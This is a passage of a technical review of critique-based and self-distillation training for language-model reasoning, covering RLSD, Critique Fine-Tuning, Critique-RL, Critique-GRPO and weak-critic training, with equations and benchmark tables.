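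Giving the teacher less revealing information reduces the damage. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, giving it only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, proposes as a general rule that the risk increases the more the information presupposes the solution. By that standard, an error message or a brief critique should be safer than a worked solution. Kaur and colleagues mention that Cursor used short text hints in this way to train its coding model, Composer 2.5.

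Another option is to adjust the teacher's internal activations, as *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does to discourage references to the hidden solution and encourage reconsideration. This improved accuracy over ordinary OPSD and returned both behaviours to about their original frequency.

### Letting the verifier set the direction

A more common remedy leaves the direction of each update to the outcome reward. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) describes the verifier as sparse but trustworthy, while the teacher's signal is dense but may be biased. Yang and colleagues therefore use the teacher only to decide how much each token contributes. Their method, RLSD, starts from GRPO's advantage A for the whole rollout and computes

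$$\hat A_t = A\,\bigl[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\bigr], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}\right)^{\operatorname{sign}(A)}$$

The clip function limits the weight w to between 0.8 and 1.2, and λ sets how much influence the teacher has. Tokens that the teacher favours get more credit in a correct rollout, and tokens that it disfavours get more blame in a wrong one. Because the factor in brackets is always positive, the teacher can never turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse.

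In the wrong rollout for 5 + 2 × 3, every token has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. Suppose the teacher gives the "2" after "5 +" a probability of 5%, the student gives it 50%, and λ is 0.5. The ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is 10, which is clipped to 1.2, and the advantage becomes −0.64. The advantage of the final "21", to which both models give a probability near 1, stays at −0.58.

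The restriction prevents the teacher from penalizing words in a correct rollout. For example, suppose the word "but" has a log-ratio of −12.70 in a correct rollout with a GRPO advantage of +1. Pure self-distillation gives the word an advantage of −12.70. Hübotter and colleagues' combination, which adds 90% of GRPO's advantage to 10% of the teacher's, gives it −0.37, which is still a penalty. RLSD gives it +0.9.

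Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that also processes images, on problems that a smaller model had failed to solve in four attempts. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO plus the OPSD loss | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD's teacher received only the final answer, whereas OPSD's received full solutions from a much larger model. Why RLSD helped so much is also unclear. Yang and colleagues started λ at 0.5 and reduced it to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. With these settings, the teacher never changed an advantage by more than 10%, and the last 150 steps were ordinary GRPO.

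*Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) also keeps the direction set by the outcome reward and adds a signal for each token. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) combines an outcome reward with matching the teacher's full distribution, on the grounds that self-distillation alone limits exploration. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* lets the direction of the teacher's influence vary from token to token.

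Because the verifier sets the direction of the update, RLSD also has the verifier's weaknesses. If the answer key is wrong, RLSD reinforces the wrong rollouts and uses the teacher only to divide the credit among their tokens. If every rollout in a group fails, A is zero and so is every token's advantage, however informative the teacher's probabilities are. Adding the teacher's advantage to GRPO's, as Hübotter and colleagues did, still produces an update for such a group, but the teacher alone determines its direction.

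## Written critiques as a training signal

When every rollout in a group fails, the outcome reward gives the update no direction, and a self-teacher that has seen the solution may push the update in a poor direction. A critique can still describe the mistake. For the rollout "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21", it might contain the quote "5 + 2 is 7" and an explanation that multiplication comes first. To use critiques to update the policy, researchers have trained models to write them, trained models on answers revised after a critique, and put the critique into a self-teacher's prompt.

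### Learning to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 questions with answers of uneven quality from educational websites and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. They then trained models to reproduce the critique c given the question x and the answer y, by maximizing log P(c | x, y). This is still imitation and uses no reward. At test time, the trained model answers the question without writing a critique.

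The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Text the model learned to write | DeepSeekMath-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| Answers by GPT-4o | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

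The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in about 20%, such as missed errors and objections to correct steps. Training on critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score to 52.0%, which was still higher than its score after training to imitate GPT-4o's own answers. One reason for this tolerance of noise may be that the critiques are a fixed set of texts, so the model has no opportunity to learn what triggers their errors.

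The same model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints, rose from 26.6% to 33.5%. But training on the answers that GPT-4o judged correct gave 32.8%, so the critiques added little on this test.

A later comparison was less favourable to training on critiques. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on critiques for about 4,000 problems, which raised its average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 53.2% to 54.2%. Imitating worked solutions gave 56.3%, and GRPO gave 63.8%. The smaller dataset may explain part of the difference, and Qwen3-8B reasoned well before this training.

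*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy with a reward instead of imitation. The policy reads a programming problem and a candidate program, writes a critique and ends with a verdict. It earns 1 if the verdict matches the program's test results and 0 otherwise. Nothing checks the critique itself. A policy that guessed would earn the reward half the time, so many rewards could reinforce reasoning unrelated to the verdict.

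These judging tasks helped when mixed with ordinary problems. Converting 20% of the training problems to judging tasks raised Qwen3-4B's average on coding benchmarks from 45.7% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 47.2%, and its score on four logic tasks from 48.8% to 52.8%. When the model trained only on judging tasks, its coding average was 44.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 44.8%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that such training makes the model better at judging programs than at writing them.

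Training the models to critique did not make them reliable at checking their own work. Ruan and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter model write ten programs per problem and judge each one 64 times, but choosing the program with the most approvals did not raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that answering directly worked better than having a model critique and revise its own answers.

### Training a critique writer for another model

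In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to write critiques. A fixed policy answers a problem, the critique model comments on the answer, and the policy revises it. The obvious reward for the critique model is 1 if the revised answer is right.

That reward made the critique writer too cautious about recommending changes. The 3-billion-parameter policy starts at 66.0% on GSM8K, so a critique writer that approved every answer would earn the reward on 66% of problems. Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. The critique writer then recommended changes too often, and the policy abandoned answers that had been right. Under each reward, the critique writer got better at recognizing one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other.

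Their solution was to train in two stages:

1. The critique writer earns a reward only for a correct verdict on the original answer.
2. It earns a reward for a correct revision, plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving away from the model that the first stage produced.

On the MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 45.7% without a critique writer. It scored 53.9% with a critique writer trained on revision rewards, an earlier method, and 58.4% with the two-stage critique writer. The earlier critique writer's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the two-stage writer. For the 3-billion-parameter models, skipping the first stage lowered MATH accuracy by only 1.0 point, since the second stage also rewards correct verdicts.

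Xi and colleagues needed an answer key but no stronger model. However, the policy's parameters do not change, so it performs better only while the critique writer is available. A lasting improvement requires training the policy on the revised answers.

### Learning from revised answers

Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called Critique-GRPO:

1. The policy writes seven rollouts for a problem. A verifier or another model scores them and supplies a critique of each.
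2. If all seven are wrong, the policy reads each rollout with its critique and writes a revised answer. The program keeps one of these, choosing a correct one if there is any.
3. The program adds the revised answer to the group and updates the policy on all eight, as if the policy had written the revised answer from the problem alone.

Step 3 lets the policy benefit without a critique at test time. If the revised answer is right, the average reward is 1/8. The method subtracts this average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revised answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125.

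Without the critique in its prompt, the policy may assign low probabilities to parts of the revised answer. Critique-GRPO therefore weights the gradient of each token in that answer by

$$\frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

where π is the token's probability given the problem alone. The weight peaks at 0.25 for a token with a probability of 10%. It is 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 0.1%, so the update concentrates on tokens that are unfamiliar but not almost impossible.

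Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. They first took a Qwen2.5-7B model that had finished GRPO training and selected the 29% of its training problems that it had failed in all four attempts. The second column shows how many of those problems it solved after revision. The other columns give average accuracy on eight benchmarks after full training runs.

| Feedback on a failed rollout | Failed problems solved | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
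|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | n/a | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Notice that the answer is wrong | 7.1% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Notice and the right answer | 6.9% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The step-by-step critiques helped revision much more, but their advantage after training was only about two points. A bare notice that an answer is wrong gives no more information than a reward of 0, yet training with it also improved on Dr. GRPO. So some of the benefit must come from letting the model try again with its failed attempt in view, and from how training uses a successful attempt. When Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B, including a randomly chosen revised answer raised the average by 0.6 points, preferring correct ones added 0.7, and the token weights added 3.1.

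The benchmark results should also be read with caution, because 3.7 points of the 4.4-point gain over Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B come from the small AMC and AIME contest sets. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 77.8%.

GPT-4o's critiques could also reveal the solution. One, for a geometry problem, ends with an outline of the correct method and the right answer. The right answer alone hardly helped the policy revise, but an outline of the method might help. Still, training didn't require a stronger model. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when trained with its own critiques, almost the same as with GPT-4o's, and 65.6% with revised answers from a weaker model. The accuracy of the verdicts did matter, since swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions destabilized training and lowered performance.

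### How much search a pointer saves

Zhang and colleagues support the method with an argument about search, which assumes that a solution has L steps with K options each and that only one sequence is right. With only a final verdict, the number of attempts needed can grow as K^L. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the number grows only as KL. If it also supplies the correct step, the number grows as L.

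Suppose a problem has six steps with ten options each. If the solver learns only whether its full solution is correct, it may need up to a million attempts, because each failure rules out only one sequence. A critique that identifies the first wrong step also confirms every step before it, so the solver can keep those steps and try another option at the faulty one. About 60 attempts are then enough, and the average is 28. If the critique also supplies the correct option, the solver needs at most six critiques.

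Suppose each critique has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that six pointers in a row are all correct is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A solver that receives pointers without corrections needs 27 of them on average, and the chance that 27 in a row are all correct is about 0.2%.

If a critique points to the wrong place, a later one may expose the damage, though the solver will need more attempts. The solver could also ask for five critiques each time and follow the majority, which would be right at least 94% of the time. Six majorities in a row would then all be right about 70% of the time. But voting helps only if the errors are independent, and a single misconception could produce the same mistake in all five critiques.

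Like Liu and colleagues' tree model of prefix rewards, the calculation overstates how much a policy can gain, because it assumes that the solver chooses blindly. The argument matters most when the policy is close to guessing, but then the policy may also struggle to act on a critique. The calculation also counts only the attempts needed to find one solution and leaves out the updates needed to learn from it.

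### Can models find the error?

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that leading models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. When told where a mistake was, the same models could often correct it, and their performance rose across five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating errors even when given a reference solution.

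It was also unclear whether the content of a critique matters. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) studied repeated prompting. According to a later summary by Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, it found that the critique's content was irrelevant to the benefit on planning problems. Prompting a model again gives it another attempt, which can help even if the critique is poor, so a test of critiques needs a control in which their content is wrong.

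### What a self-teacher does at the error

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil et al., October 2026) includes such a control. The paper examines whether a self-teacher's probabilities change at the point where the student's reasoning goes wrong, first with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt and then with a critique.

The students were Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They attempted competition mathematics and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. One model marked the errors in each wrong rollout, and the researchers kept only those that two judge models both accepted. They then measured the teacher's signal over the 20 tokens after the first error and compared it with stretches after correct sentences earlier in the same rollout:

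$$Z = \frac{\bar s_{\text{error}} - \operatorname{mean}(\bar s_{\text{correct}})}{\operatorname{std}(\bar s_{\text{correct}})}$$

Each s̄ is the average signal over one stretch. They computed Z for two signals. The localization signal is the KL divergence between the teacher's distributions with and without the extra text, on a logarithmic scale. A positive score means that the text changes the teacher's predictions more at the error than elsewhere. The correction signal is the change in the teacher's log-probability for the token the student wrote, so a negative score means that the text makes the student's mistake less likely under the teacher.

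The control subtracted the signal produced by a solution to a different problem or by a critique of a different rollout. It also subtracted the score a randomly chosen correct sentence would get, so text with no information about the error should score zero.

The first number in each table cell is the localization score, and the second is the correction score. Qwen3-1.7B was both student and teacher.

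| Text in the teacher's prompt | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 / +0.11 | +0.14 / −0.14 | +0.07 / +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 / −0.62 | +0.99 / −0.90 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
| Only the quotes from that critique | +0.71 / −0.16 | +0.94 / −0.39 | +0.69 / −0.27 |
| Only the reasons from that critique | +0.48 / −0.47 | +0.75 / −0.58 | +0.61 / −0.30 |
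| The student's own critique | +0.16 / −0.07 | +0.25 / −0.14 | +0.18 / −0.07 |

A teacher given the solution barely changed its probabilities at the student's errors, and on the harder mathematics problems it even made the wrong tokens slightly more likely. The same teacher clearly shifted probability away from the student's text when it had GPT-5.2's critique. The larger Qwen3-8B teacher and both Olmo models showed the same contrast, with one partial exception. On the logic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo also shifted probability away from its errors when given the solution, with a correction score of −0.41.

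These scores are averages, and the correction was much less consistent than the localization. In 67% to 75% of rollouts, the reaction was stronger at the error than elsewhere, but only 46% to 57% showed a correction in the right direction. Large shifts in some rollouts must account for much of the average.

Maniparambil and colleagues repeated the test with errors that people had marked in solutions from two Qwen2.5 models. Critiques again produced a much stronger localization signal than solutions did. For one of the models, the correction appeared only after they excluded the tokens that the critique quoted.

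The proposed explanation is that finding an error is itself a reasoning problem. A teacher that only scores a rollout reads it once, without writing out a comparison with the solution. A model that writes a critique can make that comparison, and the teacher then gets the result from the critique.

The critique also changed the teacher's most likely next token. With the critique, this became a word such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of the tokens examined after an error in a logic puzzle, compared with 7.7% after correct sentences. With the solution in the prompt, both figures were 4.9%. Kaur and colleagues found that training with solutions made students write "wait" less often. A critique might avoid that harm, but these measurements cover only the teacher's probabilities and don't show how a trained student would write.

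### Locating an error and explaining it

Every critique in these experiments came from a model that had been given the reference solution and told that the student's final answer was wrong. The results therefore show how well a model can compare a failed attempt with a known solution, not whether it can find a mistake on its own.

Even with this help, weaker models rarely found the error. The critique writer could list up to five suspected errors, each with a quotation and a reason. The table shows how often at least one quotation fell within five sentences of a marked error in Qwen3-1.7B's rollouts.

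| Critique writer | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (the student) | 20% | 18% | 21% |

The rollouts averaged roughly 500 sentences, so five sentences picked at random would come that close to a given error about 10% of the time, and more often in rollouts with several marked errors. The student's own critiques therefore did not do much better than chance. Some failures were clerical, as the smaller models often paraphrased the text they were supposed to quote or quoted the wrong thing.

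A critique can also explain an error correctly without locating it. In one problem, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the residue of sin(1/z), a coefficient in the function's series expansion. It answered 0 instead of 1, on the false premise that a function without poles has no residue. Its critique quoted the final answer and a line from its own prompt, neither of which was a step in the derivation. But it correctly explained that the answer was wrong because the residue at this singularity is 1.

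Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the quotation guides where the teacher reacts and the reason guides how its predictions change. The scores support the first claim more clearly than the second. Quotations alone preserved nearly all of the localization. But correction on the mathematics problems weakened about as much without the quotations as without the reasons, so it seems to need both. With the larger teacher, quotations alone produced no reliable correction on the logic puzzles or the harder mathematics. For the rollout that reached 21, quoting "5 + 2 is 7" may make the teacher rate that step as less likely without making 2 × 3 more likely.

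### From a better signal to a better student

Maniparambil and colleagues first tested whether critiques help a model continue a failed rollout. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model critiqued its own wrong rollouts, again with access to the solution, and resumed from the first sentence the critique flagged. On 19 problems it had failed in all eight attempts, 9.3% of the continuations succeeded. In the control, the model resumed from a fixed point with only a cue to correct its reasoning, and 4.3% succeeded. The two conditions differed in both the starting point and the critique, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

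They also ran two small training experiments. In the first, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo trained on four logic puzzles that it had failed in all 64 attempts. When every rollout in a group failed, the correction signal near the quoted error served as the advantage. Over 30 training steps, plain GRPO solved one puzzle by chance. Training with critiques solved two of the three puzzles that GRPO never solved. Critiques should be most useful when every attempt fails, but the evidence is one run per method on four puzzles.

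The second experiment trained an instruction-tuned Olmo model for 100 steps on 320 puzzles with four to eight people. The test puzzles had nine to eleven people.

| Training method | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO and GPT-5-mini's critiques | 56.4% |
| Self-distillation with solutions | 56.7% |
| Self-distillation with solutions and the student's own critiques | 59.3% |
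| Self-distillation with solutions and GPT-5-mini's critiques | 60.6% |

Critiques improved on both GRPO and self-distillation, and the student's own critiques provided most of the gain. They made each training step only about 6% longer. But self-distillation with solutions helped GRPO as much as the critiques did, even though a teacher with the solution had barely reacted at the student's errors. The strength of a teacher's reaction at an error is therefore a poor guide to how much the student will learn. The experiment used critiques only for groups with at least one correct rollout, so it did not test them on problems where GRPO has no signal.

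## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's critiques

Most of the critiques discussed so far came from a stronger model or from one that had seen the solution. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026), Jin and colleagues trained policies on critiques from smaller, weaker models. Training looked smooth in their single run on instruction following and erratic in their single run on science questions. The two runs differed in much more than the task, so the contrast only tentatively suggests that weak critiques suit instruction following better than exact reasoning.

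### From a weak critique to an update

One epoch of the method has five steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each problem.
2. The weaker model reads each answer and writes a critique.
3. The policy revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. A filter keeps the critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness.
5. A self-teacher with the critique in its prompt scores the original answer, and the update moves the policy toward the self-teacher's probabilities.

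The loss is the reverse KL divergence, summed over the tokens of each answer and averaged over the set S of critiques that pass the filter:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(x,y,f) \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here x is the problem, y the original answer and f the critique.

For the rollout that reached 21, the critique "Check which operation comes first" might lead to a revision that reaches 11. The critique then passes the outcome check, and the revision is not used again. Training uses the original wrong answer, where the self-teacher may now assign a lower probability to the "2" after "5 +". Critique-GRPO, by contrast, trains on the revised answer.

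A critique can pass the filter even if the original answer was correct, as long as the revision is also correct and the critique meets the rubric. The algorithm carries critiques over from one epoch to the next, so later updates include answers that earlier versions of the policy wrote.

### How much comes from the critique

Before training anything, Jin and colleagues tested whether critiques from a weaker model help a stronger model with fixed weights revise its answers. On IFEval and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 revised its answers using critiques from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B used critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% of the problems on its own.

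| Benchmark | One answer | One revised answer | Best of 16 answers | Best of 16 revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The AIME gains amount to two more problems solved in each case. The policy also has to generate twice for each revised answer, instead of once. With the number of generations held equal, eight revised answers still score higher than 16 ordinary ones on IFEval (88.1% to 77.8%) and GPQA Diamond (86.4% to 83.8%), but lower on AIME (85.0% to 86.7%). The GPQA scores for several tries are also a weak measure of ability, because each question has four options and 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Revision could therefore raise this score simply by making the answers more varied.

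Jin and colleagues tested the effect of critique quality by finding critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reusing them on the policy's other answers to the same problem. With these "worst" critiques, IFEval accuracy was still 68.3% for one answer (6.7 of the original 10.5 points of improvement) and 88.0% for the best of 16 (10.2 of the original 13). Much of the gain may therefore come from letting the policy try again with its first answer in view. But many problems probably had no such harmful critique, so the "worst" set may contain plenty of ordinary ones. The 68.3% is also hard to interpret because, with only one answer per problem, there is only one critique to choose from.

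Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) included a cleaner control in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, in which the policy revises without any critique. They varied the sizes of the models that wrote, criticized and revised an answer, and compared critiques from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B with no critique. The table gives the average gain from adding the critique in two sets of runs, each on the benchmark's own scale.

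| Task | Varying the answer writer | Varying the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | +9.7 | +10.3 |
| Logic puzzles | +8.0 | +7.9 |
| Speeding up programs | +9.0 | +11.1 |
| Summarizing news | +4.6 | +5.2 |
| Completing stories | +3.7 | +4.0 |

On these tasks, even a very weak critique improved results more than another attempt alone, and the gains extended beyond writing. The size of the critique writer mattered much less than the size of the reviser. In program optimization, changing the critique writer moved the score by at most 4 points, while changing the reviser moved it by 50. When Yang and colleagues graded samples by hand, they found that 64% of the small model's critiques on logic puzzles were not misleading, compared with 70% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model differed mainly in finding more errors.

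Weak revisers made some answers worse. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote both the answer and the critique, the revised answers scored lower than the originals in 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size. In 41 of 50 failures by the smallest reviser, it changed correct parts of the answer even though the critique was not misleading. This matters for Jin and colleagues' training runs because the policy that revised answers to science questions was much smaller than the one that revised responses to instructions.

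### Two very different training runs

Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 on instructions similar to those in IFEval, and Qwen3-4B-Base on GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset. The mean@8 score is the average accuracy over eight answers per problem.

| | Instruction following | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Phi-4 (14B) | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Critique writer | Phi-4-mini (3.8B), fine-tuned | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
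| Training examples | 2,500 | 129 |
| Epochs | 2 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Test problems | 541 | 121 |
| Loss, first and last | 10.0, 1.8 | 4.1, 16.1 |
| mean@8 before training | 61.6% | 38.2% |
| mean@8, best | 68.7% | 42.7% |
| mean@8, last | 68.7% | 39.3% |

The training score on instructions rose from 58% and exceeded 90% at several training steps. On science questions, it fluctuated between 25% and 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues suggest that scientific reasoning requires getting multiple steps exactly right. If so, a weak critique may point in a useful direction without supervising every rollout well.

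The contrast is smaller in the test scores than in the losses. Accuracy on IFEval fell from 68.1% at step 8 to 64.8% at step 14 before it recovered, a drop about as large as any in the science run. With eight answers to each of 121 science questions, sampling randomness gives each science score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, compared with about 0.7 on IFEval. Some of the unevenness in the science scores is therefore to be expected with such a small test set.

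The headline gains also compare the starting score with that of the best checkpoint, which was chosen using the test problems. On science, the untrained model got 370 of 968 sampled answers right, the best checkpoint got 413, and the final model got 380. All ten checkpoints scored above the untrained model, by 2.3 points on average, so there may be a small real gain. But all ten are compared with the same noisy starting score, and Jin and colleagues did not repeat either run with another random seed. The gain on IFEval, also averaged over checkpoints, was 5.5 points.

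On science, pass@8 reached its highest value, 76.9%, at the last epoch, when mean@8 was only 39.3%. The policy's answers had therefore become more varied without becoming much more accurate.

### Other explanations for the rising loss

The loss sums the divergence over tokens, so it can rise because answers get longer, even if the science policy is learning from its teacher. An average divergence of 0.008 per token gives a loss of 4 for an answer of 500 tokens and 16 for one of 2,000. Jin and colleagues call this loss a distillation loss for instructions and a policy-gradient loss for science. If the two were computed differently, their curves are not comparable. A policy-gradient loss also need not fall as a policy improves.

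Another possible cause is that the teacher changes along with the student, because it is the current policy with a critique in its prompt. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tested written feedback on chemistry questions and compared teachers that followed the student at different speeds. A frozen teacher worked best, whether GPT-5 mini or the student wrote the feedback. With the teacher that followed fastest, the student ended up less accurate than before training. Science questions may therefore need a more stable teacher than the one in Jin and colleagues' method, even if the critiques are good.

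The policy may also have had little to gain from its critiques at the start of training. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) measured how much better a self-teacher was than its student before training. Across six kinds of extra text on programming tasks, this initial advantage explained 95% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's final improvement. In Jin and colleagues' tests without training, weak critiques added 10.5 points on IFEval but only 1.5 on GPQA Diamond. If He and colleagues' finding applies here, the teacher's smaller initial advantage on science would alone lead us to expect a smaller gain from training. However, the tests without training used Phi-4, and Jin and colleagues do not report an equivalent figure for the Qwen pair they trained.

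The models also differed in their prior training. Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini were already instruction-tuned, and Phi-4-mini was further trained on 2,500 instructions and responses. The two Qwen models were base models, which may be worse at following a request to critique or revise.

Exact reasoning may still be harder to supervise with weak critiques, but critiques can train it when they are good enough. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems with critiques from QwQ-32B, a much larger model that had the reference solution. On 30 test problems, accuracy averaged over 12 tries reached 35.8% with critiques, 30.6% with the reference solution in the teacher's prompt and 19.7% with GRPO. These scores are from the best checkpoints, on a very small test set. QwQ-32B copied the student's correct steps into the critique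 and rewrote the wrong ones, so the critique was close to a corrected solution.

The copying mattered because when the feedback only stated that a step was correct, without repeating it, the teacher lowered the probability of many of that step's tokens. A weak critique that offers a general hint could likewise lead the teacher to penalize correct steps in a long derivation along with the error. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that self-distillation deteriorated when the teacher received only raw feedback on a failed attempt, and recovered much of the loss when the teacher also received an explanation of what caused the failure.

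### What the filter needs to know

The filter's outcome check uses the correct answer, which a weak supervisor may be unable to provide. If it could, the developer could also use those answers to train the policy with ordinary GRPO. Jin and colleagues show that weak critiques can be useful when something else identifies the successful revisions, but not that a weak model can supervise a stronger one alone.

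Even with an answer key, the outcome check is less reliable on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a policy can answer 20% of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its revised answers are then right 40% of the time, and half of those right answers are guesses. The check would credit the critique for all of them. The rubric may remove some of these critiques, but a lucky guess can easily come with a critique that sounds relevant. A response to an instruction with several constraints is less likely to pass by chance. The filter may therefore have produced noisier training data on science because of the answer format, regardless of how many steps the reasoning required.

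Without an answer key, a model would have to judge the revisions. If 40% of them are right and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, then 43% of the critiques that pass would come with a wrong revision. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) suggests that judging may be easier than solving. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the paper's questions correctly, but a far stronger model agreed with the verdicts in 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. This agreement is less impressive if the answers under review were mostly right or mostly wrong, since a judge could then do well by always giving the same verdict.

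Debate, in which models argue about an answer before a weaker judge, is one way to improve the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the models writing them can invent problems. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit came from the first critical message, and that further rounds of rebuttal barely changed the verdicts. It recommends using the verdicts as rewards only after checking that the model writing the critique can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

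### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To test whether the task itself makes the difference, one would train the same policy with the same critique writer on both tasks, after giving both models the same preparation. Both runs would use the same number of problems, the same learning rate and test sets of similar size. One would report the loss per token, repeat each run with several seeds, and either choose the checkpoint using separate problems or use the last one. One would also need to measure how often the filter passes a bad critique on each task, since equally good critiques can still lead to different training data.

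To isolate the critique's contribution, Jin and colleagues could have given the teacher a critique of a different problem, let the policy revise without a critique, or used the answer key for GRPO instead. They trained none of these alternatives. Kara and Ersoy's comparison of critiques with reference solutions is better controlled, because only the text in the teacher's prompt changes, but their GRPO run necessarily differs in its algorithm and number of rollouts.

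### Other uses of weak models' mistakes

Other work tries to give the stronger model better advice without changing its parameters. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, August 2026) starts from the observation that small and large models of the same family tend to make the same kinds of mistake. The ranking of error types in three small Qwen models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with less than 0.5 between Qwen and Llama models.

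Wu and colleagues collected the small models' wrong answers to about 15,000 mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini, which is more capable than the small models, then labelled the errors and wrote a critique of each answer. When the large model solves a new problem, it receives up to five of these examples, chosen to cover the most common errors in its model family. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark with different examples in its prompt.

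| Examples in the prompt | MATH |
|---|---|
| Fixed correct solutions | 80.5% |
| Correct solutions retrieved for the problem | 81.1% |
| Small models' wrong answers, without critiques | 81.0% |
| Critiques not matched to error types | 81.4% |
| Critiques with shuffled error labels | 81.6% |
| Critiques matched to the family's common errors | 84.0% |

Putting five fixed correct solutions in the prompt raised accuracy from 63.2% to 80.5% on its own, and adding critiques to them gained less than a point more. Choosing critiques of mistakes that the model was likely to make produced a larger gain. Critiques of Llama models' mistakes also helped the Qwen model, but less, bringing its accuracy to 82.3%. The full method beat a majority vote over five answers by only 0.8 points on MATH, and none of its differences from the best alternative on AMC or AIME problems was statistically significant.

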